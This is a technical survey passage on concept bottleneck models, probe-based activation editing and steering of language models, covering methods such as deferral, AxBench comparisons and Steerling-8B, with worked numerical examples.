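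Asking an expert only about the values the model is unsure of ignores what that expert is good at. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) trains the model to consider both when deciding whether to ask. Each concept predictor can output "present", "absent" or "defer". If it outputs "defer", the label predictor receives the expert's answer for that concept. The label predictor can also defer the final decision to the expert.

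For each concept, the model pays 1 if it answers and is wrong. If it defers, it pays a fixed charge λ for the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. Suppose that for a particular X-ray the model is right with probability p(x) and the expert with probability q(x). Answering costs 1 − p(x) on average, and deferring costs λ + 1 − q(x), so deferring is cheaper when

q(x) − p(x) > λ

This applies the break-even rule to each case separately. If λ is 0.1 and the expert is right 80 per cent of the time, the model should defer only when its own chance of being right is below 70 per cent.

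Training can't minimise these error counts directly, so Pugnana and colleagues use a smooth loss. It rewards the correct answer and, on examples where the expert was right, "defer" as well. They prove that minimising this loss also minimises the error counts, provided that the predictors share no trainable parameters and the label loss doesn't affect the concept predictors. To meet these conditions, they train a shared image encoder, freeze it, and then fit a separate predictor for each concept.

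The method needs training data that includes the expert's own answers, right or wrong, which few hospitals will have for every concept. For CUB, Pugnana and colleagues simulated the answers from the annotators' stated certainty. How much the method automates also depends on λ. On synthetic data, when λ was below 0.05, the system handed every final decision to the human, which gave perfect accuracy.

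The loss also weights errors in all concepts equally, whether or not a concept affects the label. The expert may therefore spend time on values that hardly affect the final prediction.

### More accurate concepts, less accurate labels

A corrector can raise average concept accuracy and still make the predicted labels less accurate. Suppose the true label depends only on narrowing, and the label predictor uses only that concept. A radiologist's corrections raise accuracy on spurs from 70 to 90 per cent but lower it on narrowing from 95 to 90 per cent. Average concept accuracy then rises from 82.5 to 90 per cent, while label accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent.

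Small error rates also add up when a label depends on many concepts. In the benchmark's Sudoku task, a board is valid only if all 27 concepts are true. If a person checks each concept with 90 per cent accuracy, and the mistakes are independent, only 6 per cent of valid boards will be labelled valid. At 95 per cent accuracy, the figure rises to only 25 per cent.

Setting concepts to their true values can still make a model's predictions worse, for the reasons given earlier, and the risk is greater when a machine produced the concept labels used in training. *Measuring What Matters* tested this on Derm7pt, a set of skin images that clinicians labelled for seven concepts. A CBM trained on the clinicians' labels improved from 69.0 to 83.8 per cent when all seven concepts were corrected. A second model, trained on CLIP's scores of how well each image matched each concept's name, started at 69.7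 per cent, fell to 60.0 after up to two true corrections and recovered only to 68.8 after all seven.

The same comparison on 25 of CUB's bird species gave a starker result, though from a single training run. Correcting every concept raised the accuracy of the model trained on human labels from 39.6 to 70.6 per cent, but lowered that of the model trained on CLIP's labels from 84.8 to 44.5 per cent. A hospital that labels its concepts by machine to save money may get a model that its radiologists can't usefully correct.

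## Editing hidden activations to match concept values

Every correction so far has gone into a layer that training built to hold concepts. A hospital may already use an ordinary network that goes straight from the X-ray to the grade, with no such layer to correct. Laguna and colleagues instead edit the network's hidden activations, one case at a time:

1. Choose a hidden layer and train a probe q to predict the concepts from its activations z, using a small set of examples with concept labels.
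2. For a new image, write down the desired concept values c′. These are the user's values for the concepts she corrects and the probe's own predictions for the rest.
3. Search for activations z′ that are close to z and at which the probe's output is close to c′.
4. Run the rest of the network, f, on z′.

In one example, a network mistakes a grizzly bear for an otter. The probe gives "fierce" a probability of 0.08, "timid" 0.91, "muscle" 0.03 and "walks" 0.09. A user sets these to 1, 0, 1 and 1, and the network then predicts a grizzly bear. Editing also works with values that are false for the image. In another example, it changes the network's correct prediction of a grizzly bear to a polar bear.

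Ideally, z′ would be the nearest vector at which the probe's output equals c′ exactly. But a probe that outputs probabilities reaches 1 only in the limit, so an exact match could require infinitely large activations. Laguna and colleagues therefore minimise a sum of two terms over z′:

λ · L_c(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

L_c is the concept loss, which is small when the probe's output matches the request, and d is the distance from the original activations. A larger λ puts more weight on the request. (It is a different λ from the one that weights concept labels in joint training.)

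### The edit for one linear probe

With one concept, a linear probe w·z + b, a target t, squared loss and squared distance, the solution has a simple formula. The sum to minimise is

λ(w·z′ + b − t)² + ‖z′ − z‖²

Setting its gradient to zero gives

z′ = z + λ(t − w·z′ − b)w

so the edit moves z along w. The bracket is the gap that remains after the edit. Call it r, and call the gap before the edit r₀ = t − w·z − b. Taking the product of both sides with w shows that r = r₀ − λr‖w‖², or r = r₀ / (1 + λ‖w‖²). Substituting this for the bracket gives

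z′ = z + λ(t − w·z − b)w / (1 + λ‖w‖²)

Suppose the probe for a bone spur has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = 0, and an X-ray produces the activations (1, 0.5). The probe's output is 1.0. A radiologist says there is no spur, so t = 0.

| λ | Edited activations | Probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.90, 0.37) | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | (0.73, 0.14) | 0.56 |
| 3.2 | (0.54, −0.11) | 0.24 |
| No limit | (0.40, −0.30) | 0 |

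For yes-or-no concepts, Laguna and colleagues use cross-entropy instead of squared loss. With one linear probe, the edit still moves the activation along w, but there is no formula for how far, so they find z′ by gradient descent, which takes seconds for a batch of images.

The effect on the grade depends on f. If f is linear with weights v, the score changes by v·(z′ − z). With v = (1, 1), the complete edit in the last row lowers the score by 1.4. With v = (0.8, −0.6), the same edit still changes the probe's output from 1 to 0, but the score and the predicted grade stay the same because v is perpendicular to w.

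### Choosing λ, the probe, the distance and the layer

Laguna and colleagues used λ = 0.8 in their main experiments without tuning it. When they tried values from 0.2 to 3.2 on synthetic data and the AwA2 animal dataset, larger values made corrections more effective. But all their corrections used the true concept values, and a larger λ would also give a radiologist's mistakes more influence.

The main experiments use linear probes, but a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer made corrections more effective on both datasets. Edits based on a nonlinear probe can move the activations in different directions for different images, whereas edits based on a linear probe for one concept always move them along the same line.

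The usual distance is Euclidean. Cosine distance, which measures only the angle between two vectors, worked less well on ordinary networks, and corrections made with it slightly reduced performance on AwA2. One weakness is that it ignores length. The cosine distance between the original activations and the same activations doubled is zero, although doubling them also doubles the output of a linear probe with b = 0 and may change the prediction completely.

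Laguna and colleagues edited one fixed layer in each network, usually the second of the four layers that follow the main image-processing part. The best kind of probe may depend on the layer. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) found that in the language model BERT, nonlinear edits were more reliable in early and middle layers and linear edits in later ones.

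The probe can be trained on a very small labelled set. The main experiment on synthetic data used 10,000 labelled examples, but Laguna and colleagues found that corrections still helped with 50, after also retraining f on those examples. The performance of CBMs and post hoc CBMs dropped more with so few examples.

### When concept directions overlap

A CBM with one number per concept gives each concept its own unit, so overwriting one leaves the others unchanged. But probe directions can overlap, in which case a second edit can partly undo the first.

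In this example, two linear probes have directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation starts at the origin, where both probes output 0. The user wants the first probe to output 1 and the second to output 0. The table shows complete edits, with no limit on λ.

| Procedure | Final activations | First output | Second output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First probe, then second | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
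| Second probe, then first | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Both together | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

Neither order of edits satisfies both requests. In the first row, the first edit moves the activations to (1, 0), which raises the second probe's output to 0.6. The second edit returns that output to 0 but lowers the first probe's output to 0.64. In the second row, the second probe's output is already 0, so the first edit changes nothing, and the later edit then moves that output away from 0.

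Solving the two equations together gives an activation that satisfies both. The first requires z₁ = 1, and the second requires 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ = 0, so z₂ = −0.75. Alternating between the separate edits would also approach this point, because each round cuts the remaining gap in the first output to 36 per cent of its previous size.

Laguna and colleagues' objective covers all the concepts at once, so it avoids the problem if the user enters her corrections together. If she enters them one at a time, the software should return to the original z after each correction and solve again for all the corrections so far. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) describes a similar precaution for deleting concepts, which is to remove the whole space spanned by several concept directions in one step.

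Meeting both requests jointly requires a move of 1.25 from the origin, whereas meeting the first alone requires a move of only 1. The distance grows as the two directions become more similar. If their cosine were 0.95 instead of 0.6, meeting the same two requests would require a move of 3.2.

Directions often overlap because concepts occur together in the training images. Among the celebrity faces in CelebA, beards and neckties both appear mostly on men, so their directions are similar. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, fit all the directions together and add the penalty

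‖CCᵀ − I‖²

where each row of C is one concept's direction, scaled to length 1. The penalty is zero when all the directions are perpendicular. For the two directions above, it is 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. A moderate penalty made the directions almost perpendicular and barely changed how well they separated images with and without each concept, on average. Some concepts lost more than others, with "young" losing the most. A very heavy penalty produced perpendicular directions that no longer tracked the concepts.

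Erogullari and colleagues also measured the side effects of removing a concept. They trained a network to recognise blond hair after stamping a date on 40 per cent of the blond photographs and 0.5 per cent of the others, so the network learned to rely on the stamp. They also added a white box to half of the stamped photographs and a tenth of the rest, which made the directions for stamp and box overlap. Removing the original stamp direction helped slightly when every test photograph had a stamp, but it made the network much less accurate on clean photographs. Removing the adjusted direction worked well on both.

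Perpendicular directions also make the order of edits irrelevant, but they may hide a conflict without resolving it. If we replace the second probe's direction (0.6, 0.8) with (0, 1), the point (1, 0) satisfies both requests, but the old probe still outputs 0.6 there. The replacement helps if the directions overlapped only because of the images used to train the probe. If f itself responds to (0.6, 0.8), the edit still changes both concepts.

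### Ordinary networks compared with CBMs

Laguna and colleagues compared edited networks with CBMs and post hoc CBMs by giving each model the true values for random sets of concepts. They report AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. The table shows each model's AUROC before any corrections. The last row is for an ordinary network after the fine-tuning described below.

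| Model | Synthetic data, complete concepts | AwA2 | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.686 | 0.996 | 0.789 |
| CBM | 0.713 | 0.988 | 0.765 |
| Post hoc CBM | 0.707 | 0.996 | 0.801 |
| Fine-tuned network | 0.695 | 0.996 | 0.808 |

On synthetic data, corrections improved the ordinary network but helped the CBM considerably more. The data suited the CBM because 30 known concepts fully determined the label.

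In a second version, the label also depended on 90 concepts that the models never received. The ordinary network now outperformed the CBM, because its activations could carry information about the missing concepts and a small edit preserved most of it. Corrections made the post hoc CBM worse, even with a residual channel. Laguna and colleagues suspect leakage. Another possible cause is that they trained the post hoc CBM's label predictor only on the probe's outputs, not on true concept values.

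Corrections helped ordinary networks on AwA2 and the CUB birds. On the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the ordinary networks didn't improve when they received true concept values, and the post hoc CBMs improved slightly, stayed the same or got worse.

This failure is striking because the label is easy to predict from the concepts. The label records whether the X-ray shows any finding, and 12 of the 13 concepts are findings, such as pneumonia or a fracture. The other is the presence of a medical device. A doctor who has confirmed pneumonia already knows the label. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the networks may not rely strongly on these concepts, in which case f is like the perpendicular label predictor in the earlier example.

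### Fine-tuning for intervenability

If f ignores the edits, one can retrain it to respond to them. Intervenability, the average fall in task loss after a correction, is a poor training target by itself, because a network can increase it by making worse predictions before the correction. Laguna and colleagues combine it with the ordinary task loss:

(1 − β) · L(f(z), y) + β · L(f(z′), y)

averaged over the labelled examples and the sampled corrections. This equals the ordinary loss minus β times intervenability. They set β to 1, which leaves only the loss after the edit. Each training step sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, finds z′ as before, and adjusts f to predict the label from z′. The layers that produce z stay fixed, and so does the probe.

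In the earlier comparison, this retraining gave the synthetic network an intervention curve like a CBM's. When the concepts were incomplete, it also made corrections more effective than in the original network, which had already outperformed the CBM. On AwA2 and both chest X-ray datasets, the fine-tuned network outperformed the CBM. Its predicted probabilities were also more realistic. On MIMIC-CXR, their Brier score, a measure of squared error, fell from 0.444 to 0.314.

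The fine-tuned network was visibly less accurate than the original on CUB before any corrections, and on CIFAR-10 its AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.873. CLIP supplied the concept labels for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and fine-tuning still beat the alternatives on both. Those tests did not include an ordinary CBM for comparison, because retraining the large image model behind them would have cost too much.

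Extra labelled data alone doesn't explain the gains. Laguna and colleagues also fine-tuned on the same examples in two other ways, either adding a loss for predicting the concepts or appending the concept values to the activations, with 0.5 for any unknown value. On the synthetic data with incomplete concepts, both of the resulting networks gained less from corrections than the original network did.

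The comparison with CBMs is less fair. Fine-tuning trains f on corrected inputs, but the CBMs in these tests had no such training, so the fine-tuned network's lead might shrink against a CBM trained with simulated corrections. The CBMs were also all jointly trained, although the other two training schemes gave similar results on the synthetic data and MIMIC-CXR.

Fine-tuning also changes what the edit does. In the synthetic experiments, f is a single linear layer, so fine-tuning changes its weights v until movements along the probe directions have a useful effect on the score. This could help explain why 50 labelled examples were enough. Each linear probe in that network has 257 numbers to fit, so 50 examples can't determine its direction, but f can learn to respond to whatever direction the probe uses. The radiologist can correct the fine-tuned network, but she can't learn from its response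 how the original network used the concept.

### Activations that no image produces

An edit can make the probe output the desired value and still give f activations unlike any it has processed before. Suppose two hidden units have activations (0, 0) for every X-ray without a spur and (1, 1) for every X-ray with one. A probe that uses only the first unit, with w = (1, 0), is perfectly accurate. The shortest edit from (0, 0) that brings its output to 1 ends at (1, 0), which no X-ray produces.

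If f averages the two units, the edit has half the effect of a real spur. If f also contains a unit that computes max(0, z₁ − z₂), that unit outputs 0 for every real X-ray but 1 after the edit. f was never trained with this unit active, so the grade could change for a reason unrelated to spurs.

Laguna and colleagues looked for such shifts in the synthetic data by plotting original and edited activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The edited activations mostly stayed near the originals with λ = 0.2, but many fell outside the normal range with λ = 0.4. Their default was 0.8, and they found larger values more effective, so the most effective settings on this dataset also moved the activations furthest.

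Edits that don't use probes can also push activations outside their normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, studied edits that copy part of one input's activations into another's. Suppose normal activations fill a disc of radius r, with one input's activations at (r, 0) and another's at (0, r), measured from the centre. Combining the first coordinate of the first with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from the centre. They prove that some such combination falls outside the normal range unless that range is a box aligned with the coordinate axes. They also tested three common editing methods, and with each one the edited activations differed more from normal activations than normal activations differed from each other.

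Leaving the range is sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the output. Grant and colleagues argue that the danger comes from edits that activate parts of the network that normal inputs don't activate, like the max unit above. Such an edit may still produce the output the researcher expected, so checking the final prediction isn't enough to detect the problem. Grant and colleagues added a training loss that keeps edited activations closer to normal ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, it reduced the shift without making the edits less accurate.

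Another approach is to restrict the directions in which an edit can move. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) finds the unedited activations nearest to the current point and the main directions in which these neighbours vary. It keeps only the part of the probe's gradient that lies along those directions, and limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. It trains a new probe after every eight steps, because the activations may still contain information that the old probe missed. In the two-unit example, the neighbours vary only along the diagonal, so this rule would turn a step of (1, 0) into (0.5, 0.5). Further steps would approach (1, 1), where real X-rays with spurs lie.

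Avitan and colleagues tested the method on text and on CelebA images, in 119 settings. For a similar amount of removal, the restricted edits damaged other concepts less than unrestricted ones did. But the edits erased concepts, which is easier to specify than setting a spur to "present", so the experiments don't show how well the restriction would work for corrections.

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) describes a simpler way to choose the new value. It adds a small concept layer to a trained image generator and changes a concept by swapping its logits. If "smiling" has a logit of 2 and "not smiling" has −1, they become −1 and 2, so the user doesn't have to choose the size of the change. During training, the added encoder predicts the concepts again from the edited activations, and a loss penalises any mismatch with the requested values.

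### Can an edit change one concept alone?

In 2020, Koh and colleagues gave two reasons for preferring a CBM to a probe. The first was that CBMs predicted the concepts more accurately. Linear probes on their ordinary bird classifier got 9 per cent of the CUB concepts wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the CBMs. On the knee X-rays, the best probe had an average concept error (RMSE) of 0.68, compared with 0.53.

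The gap between a linear probe and a CBM in predicting concepts varies with the data. In the experiments of Laguna and colleagues, a linear probe on the ordinary network was clearly worse than the CBM on the synthetic concepts, with an average AUROC of 0.716 against 0.837. The two were nearly equal on AwA2 (0.991 and 0.993) and MIMIC-CXR (0.743 and 0.744), although on MIMIC-CXR the CBM did better on a measure that gives more weight to finding rare positives. The chest X-ray networks still didn't respond to corrections, so a probe that matches a CBM's accuracy doesn't guarantee that edits will work.

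The second reason was that even a good probe doesn't show how to change one concept alone. The objective above provides a definite procedure, which is designed to keep the probe's output for every uncorrected concept the same. This protects only the concepts that the probe covers. If the spur direction overlaps with the direction for the patient's age, and the probe doesn't cover age, the objective doesn't prevent the edit from changing the model's representation of age as well.

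It also matters who checks the result. The search chooses z′ to satisfy one particular probe, so that probe's approval is weak evidence. Canby and colleagues therefore trained separate validation probes on different data and used them to score edits in BERT. The task was to fill in a missing verb, as in "the boy with the keys … the door", where the verb has to agree with "boy". They edited the activations to make the subject plural and measured two things:

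- **Completeness** is how closely the validation probe's prediction for the subject matches the requested value.
- **Selectivity** is how little the validation probe's prediction changes for another property, here whether the noun just before the verb ("keys") is singular or plural.

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but poor completeness. Canby and colleagues combined the two scores with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. For example, an edit with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores 0.64.

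They tested six methods. Three resemble the X-ray procedure because they follow the gradient of a nonlinear probe towards a requested value, with a fixed limit on how far each activation may move. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable in all layers. Methods that wrote in a new value were much more reliable than methods that only erased the old one, which is encouraging for corrections. More reliable edits also had larger effects on the verbs that BERT predicted.

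These results come from one language model and two grammatical properties, so they don't show how selective an edit to a chest X-ray network would be. But they suggest that the second objection still applies. Someone who edits an ordinary network can get a better prediction, particularly after fine-tuning, even when the edit also changes other concepts.

Some networks may also be easier to edit than others. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) found that edits could remove a first name from the text in every language model tested, but inserting a different name was harder in models whose concept directions were further from perpendicular.

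Changing one concept alone can also conflict with keeping the activations in their normal range. If every X-ray with a spur in the training data also showed narrowing, the activations would vary only in directions that change both signs. An edit restricted to those directions can't add a spur without adding narrowing, and an edit that adds only the spur gives f a combination it has never processed. A hospital can learn how f performs on that combination only by testing it on patients who have one sign without the other.

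## Steering language models with added directions or a concept layer

A radiologist who edits a network's activations knows where the edit should end. If the spur is absent, the probe should output 0. Someone who wants a language model to write more politely has no such target, because a reply that doesn't exist yet has no true politeness value. The usual method, called steering, does without a target:

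1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in the concept, such as a polite and a rude reply to the same question.
2. Run them through the model and record the activations at one layer.
3. Subtract the average for the rude texts from the average for the polite ones. The result is a steering vector v.
4. While the model writes, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where α is the strength.

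Suppose a politeness probe scores one reply −1 and another 4. A probe-based edit with a target of 3 raises the first score by 4 and lowers the second by 1. Steering that adds 3 to each score changes them to 2 and 7, although the second reply was already polite enough.

The method has no rule for choosing the size of α. Engineers at the finance company Ramp tuned three strengths for the concept of their own company and then reused them for other concepts. They found that a strength that gently moved the text towards expense management could make it incoherent when the concept was 17th-century Dutch painting. They also found, in tests on a Qwen model, that steering early layers damaged the grammar and steering late ones made the text less fluent.

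### Side effects on overlapping concepts

Suppose the direction for "polite" is (1, 0) and the direction for "formal" is (0.8, 0.6). Both have length 1, and the cosine between them is 0.8. For an activation vector of (1, 2), the politeness reading is 1 and the formality reading is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2.

Adding the "polite" direction with a strength of 4 gives (5, 2). Politeness rises by 4, to 5, but formality also rises by 3.2, to 5.2. In general, adding one direction of length 1 changes the reading along another by

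strength × cosine

The same rule applies when a user combines vectors. Adding both directions, each with a strength of 4, raises each reading by 4 + 3.2 = 7.2, almost twice the intended amount.

As with overlapping probes, solving for both strengths together avoids the side effect but requires a longer move. Here, raising politeness by 4 without changing formality takes a move of length 6.7 instead of 4.

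### When the vector pushes the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested the method on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, using 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions. Each question had one answer that showed a particular trait and one that didn't. They computed the vector from the activations at the answer letter, and randomised the letters so that the vector would not simply represent the letter "A".

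They then added the vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the answer that showed the trait. The slope of a line fitted to these differences measures how well the vector steers.

The slope varied widely from question to question. In several datasets, it was negative for almost half of the questions, so the vector pushed the model away from the trait it was supposed to add. The average slope can still be positive, which makes the vector appear to work. For example, if half the questions have a slope of 2 and the other half −1, the average is 0.5.

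The answer format explained part of the variation. For some traits, the model was easier to steer when the matching answer was B, and for others when it was A. Randomising the letters balanced the examples used to build the vector, but it didn't make the model equally easy to steer towards either letter.

Tan and colleagues also computed vectors under one prompt and used them under others that encouraged or discouraged the trait. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to keep working, though less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually steer a model towards something it would not otherwise do.

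*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) identifies two warning signs that a steering vector may be unreliable, both of which a developer can check before steering the model. The first is poor agreement between the pairs of positive and negative examples used to build the vector, measured by the average cosine between each pair's activation difference and the final vector. If two pairs have differences of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), the vector is (1, 0) and the agreement is 0.995. Differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same vector, but the agreement is only 0.45. The second warning sign is overlap between the activations of the positive and negative examples.

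### Strength and fluency

Multiple-choice tests can't show what steering does to longer text. Suppose someone steers a model towards the concept of bridges, and the next word in a sentence should be "the". Ignoring all other words, the logit is 5 for "the" and 1 for "bridge". If each unit of steering strength adds 1 to the logit for "bridge", its probability is 12 per cent at a strength of 2, 50 per cent at 4 and 98 per cent at 8. The steering vector pushes in the same direction at every position, so a strong one can make the model write "bridge" repeatedly.

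*Beyond Multiple Choice* (2026) tested steering on summaries of dialogues, news articles and scientific papers. Steering could control the topic, sentiment, toxicity and reading level of the summaries, but strong steering consistently led to repetition and false statements. Prompting alone preserved quality but gave weaker control. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality.

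### The AxBench comparison

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering methods on 500 concepts, using the versions of the language model Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The model had to follow an ordinary instruction while bringing the concept into its reply. A separate language model gave each reply three scores from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score is their harmonic mean.

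The comparison included prompting, difference-in-means vectors, fine-tuning methods and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. It learns without concept labels, so someone then has to work out what each direction, or feature, represents. LoReFT, one of the fine-tuning methods, trains a small module that edits the activations.

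The table gives scores for steering at layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 20 of the larger one, except for prompting, which isn't applied at a particular layer.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.777 |
| Difference in means | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| SAE features | 0.177 | 0.191 |

On the larger model, prompting scored more than three times as high as difference in means. Yet difference in means was among the best methods for detecting concepts in text, so a direction that works well for detecting a concept can work poorly for making the model produce it.

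Higher strengths also made the model follow its instructions less well. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept, which probably favours steering vectors over a system that uses one strength for all concepts.

### Replies to AxBench

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this comparison underrated SAEs. When they used supervision to select and label the features, SAEs came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method. This improves on the earlier result but gives up some of the appeal of a method that learns its features without labels. SAEs also still score below prompting, which beat LoRA in the original comparison.

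Other researchers train the added vector to produce good replies instead of computing it from averages. Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L10^G2B* (2026), a page on a site that collects benchmark results, lists one trained vector at 0.803 on the smaller model, ahead of prompting at 0.698. For the larger model, Wizwand's *Concept Steering on AXBENCH D_L20^G9B* (2026) lists the best trained vector at 0.905 and prompting at 1.079. Small gaps may not mean much because the results come from different papers, but difference in means scored only about 0.3 on both models, which suggests that its weakness comes largely from how it finds the vector.

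*On representation steering*, a note on a Stanford website, advises researchers to start with a prompting baseline and to compare efficiency as well as performance. A steering vector may be worth using even if it scores slightly lower than a steering prompt, because the prompt adds tokens (words or pieces of words) to every request and the vector does not.

### Text classifiers with a concept layer

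The alternative is to build named concepts into the language model. *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) added a concept layer to models that classify reviews. In a restaurant review, for example, the concept "food" can be positive, negative or unknown.

This is a CBM for text. Because the review already exists, a reader can check what it says about the food and correct the predicted concept in the usual way. The 2023 paper reports that such corrections were effective. It also used ChatGPT to propose and label extra concepts. This saves work but needs caution, because some image models trained on machine-made labels became less accurate when their predicted concepts were replaced with true values.

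Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built larger classifiers, with up to 476 concepts. In one test, they switched off the concept "overpriced" in a model that labels Yelp reviews as positive or negative. The prediction changed from negative to positive for 2,726 test reviews. A separate language model judged that 79 per cent of these reviews complained about the price, so the edit mostly affected the intended reviews.

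Switching off the concept changed what the model counts as a bad review, but it didn't correct mistakes. The classifier was about 98 per cent accurate, so most of those reviews were presumably negative according to the customers who wrote them. A user may want the new standard if prices vary from place to place.

### Setting a concept while the model writes

Sun and colleagues also built a version that writes text. They added two parallel layers to Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. One layer has a unit for each named concept, such as sport or business in a model of news articles. The other is a residual channel of unlabelled units, which is needed because a handful of topics can't determine the next word. A final linear layer computes the logit of every next token from both layers.

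To make the model write about sport, they set the sport unit to 100 and the other concept units to 0. The 100, which isn't a true value for any text, works like the strength α because the final layer multiplies it by fixed weights. If the weight from "sport" to the word "goal" is 0.03, the setting adds 3 to that word's logit at every step, which multiplies the word's odds by about 20 compared with a setting of 0.

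Sun and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the concept from the residual channel, and trained the channel to make those predictions uninformative, so that the channel would not counteract the setting. A linear classifier is a reasonable choice because the layer that reads the channel is also linear.

They tested the model by generating 100-token passages without a prompt and having another classifier judge whether each passage matched the chosen concept. The table shows how often the passages matched. The chance column gives the rate expected if the setting had no effect on the text.

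| Dataset | Concepts | Chance (%) | Without the extra training (%) | With it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 2 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 50 | 69 | 95 |
| AG News | 4 | 25 | 52 | 85 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7 | 21 | 76 |

Without the extra training, the success rate was close to chance on the film reviews but two to three times the chance level on AG News and DBpedia. Sun and colleagues describe these results as close to random, which is fair only for the film reviews. The extra training still made a large difference on every dataset.

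They measured fluency by perplexity, which is higher when another language model finds the text harder to predict. On Yelp reviews, perplexity was 13.0 for the concept model and 6.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned Llama 3. They consider such differences too small to matter, since text that isn't fluent can reach about 500. But perplexity can miss repetition, one of the main faults of strong steering, because repeated text is easy to predict.

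They also built a chatbot with separate units for harmful questions and harmful answers. It detected harmful questions almost perfectly. Its answers followed the user's setting 91 per cent of the time, which leaves a 9 per cent failure rate that is high for a safety control.

### Steerling-8B

The company Guide Labs released a much larger attempt in February 2026. Its announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), claims that controlling concepts can replace thousands of safety training examples. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and its tests.

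Steerling-8B has 8 billion parameters and writes by filling in blocks of 64 masked tokens. Before the output layer, a concept module splits the activations h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?*, an account of running the model, reports 33,732 named concepts and 101,196 unnamed ones. The module multiplies each concept's learned vector by the concept's predicted probability. The remainder is the part of h that the named and unnamed concepts fail to reproduce, so the three parts add up to h unless someone edits them.

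An edit in the concept layer works only if the remainder stays fixed. Suppose h is (3, 1), the named part is (1, 0), and the other two parts, one of which is the remainder, are each (1, 0.5). If a user removes the named part and keeps the others, the output layer receives (2, 1). If the software recalculated the remainder after the edit, the remainder would become (2, 0.5) and the output layer would receive (3, 1) again.

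On its software page, Guide Labs calls the remainder a small correction term. But when Madsen and colleagues tested a version without it, performance dropped so much that they kept the term. Before instruction tuning, the model's named and unnamed concepts together accounted for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to the logits. This figure doesn't separate out the named concepts, which are the ones a user can look up.

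Guide Labs' *Steering Interpretable Language Models* describes removing a concept by deleting its contribution in the concept layer, which is close to setting a concept to 0 in a CBM. To add a concept, Madsen and colleagues instead scale its learned vector to length 1 and add this direction to the activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards.

They calibrate the strength for each concept. If the target increase is 5, a direction that raises the logit of its most favoured token by 0.5 per unit of strength gets a strength of 10, and one that raises it by 2 per unit gets 2.5. This addresses the problem the Ramp engineers had with using the same strengths for every concept.

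To steer several concepts at once, they add the vectors and scale the sum to length 1. If the vectors are perpendicular and equally long, each concept gets 71 per cent of the strength it would get alone when there are two vectors, and 32 per cent when there are ten. Calibration then adjusts the overall strength but not the balance between the concepts.

Suppressing a concept by subtracting its contributions to the logits can make other words more likely. Suppose a publishing concept adds 2 to the logit for "journal" and subtracts 1.5 from the logit for "problem". Subtracting the whole concept makes "journal" less likely but also raises the logit for "problem" by 1.5. Madsen and colleagues saw this happen with unrelated words, so their correction to the logits subtracts only the positive contributions. They also push the hidden activations away from the concept.

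Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) demonstrates suppression on a prompt that had led the model to write instructions for explosive devices. This example doesn't show how often the method works.

### The steering tests on Steerling-8B

Madsen and colleagues tested 72 randomly chosen concepts. The model continued a fixed prompt for 128 tokens, and a language model gave the text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The prompting condition put the concept's name and description before the prompt. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the two average scores.

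| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After pretraining, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After further training, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steered text expressed the concept more strongly than prompted text, but its quality was lower. Most of the quality gap arose because prompting improved the text. Steering lowered quality by only 0.136 compared with no steering.

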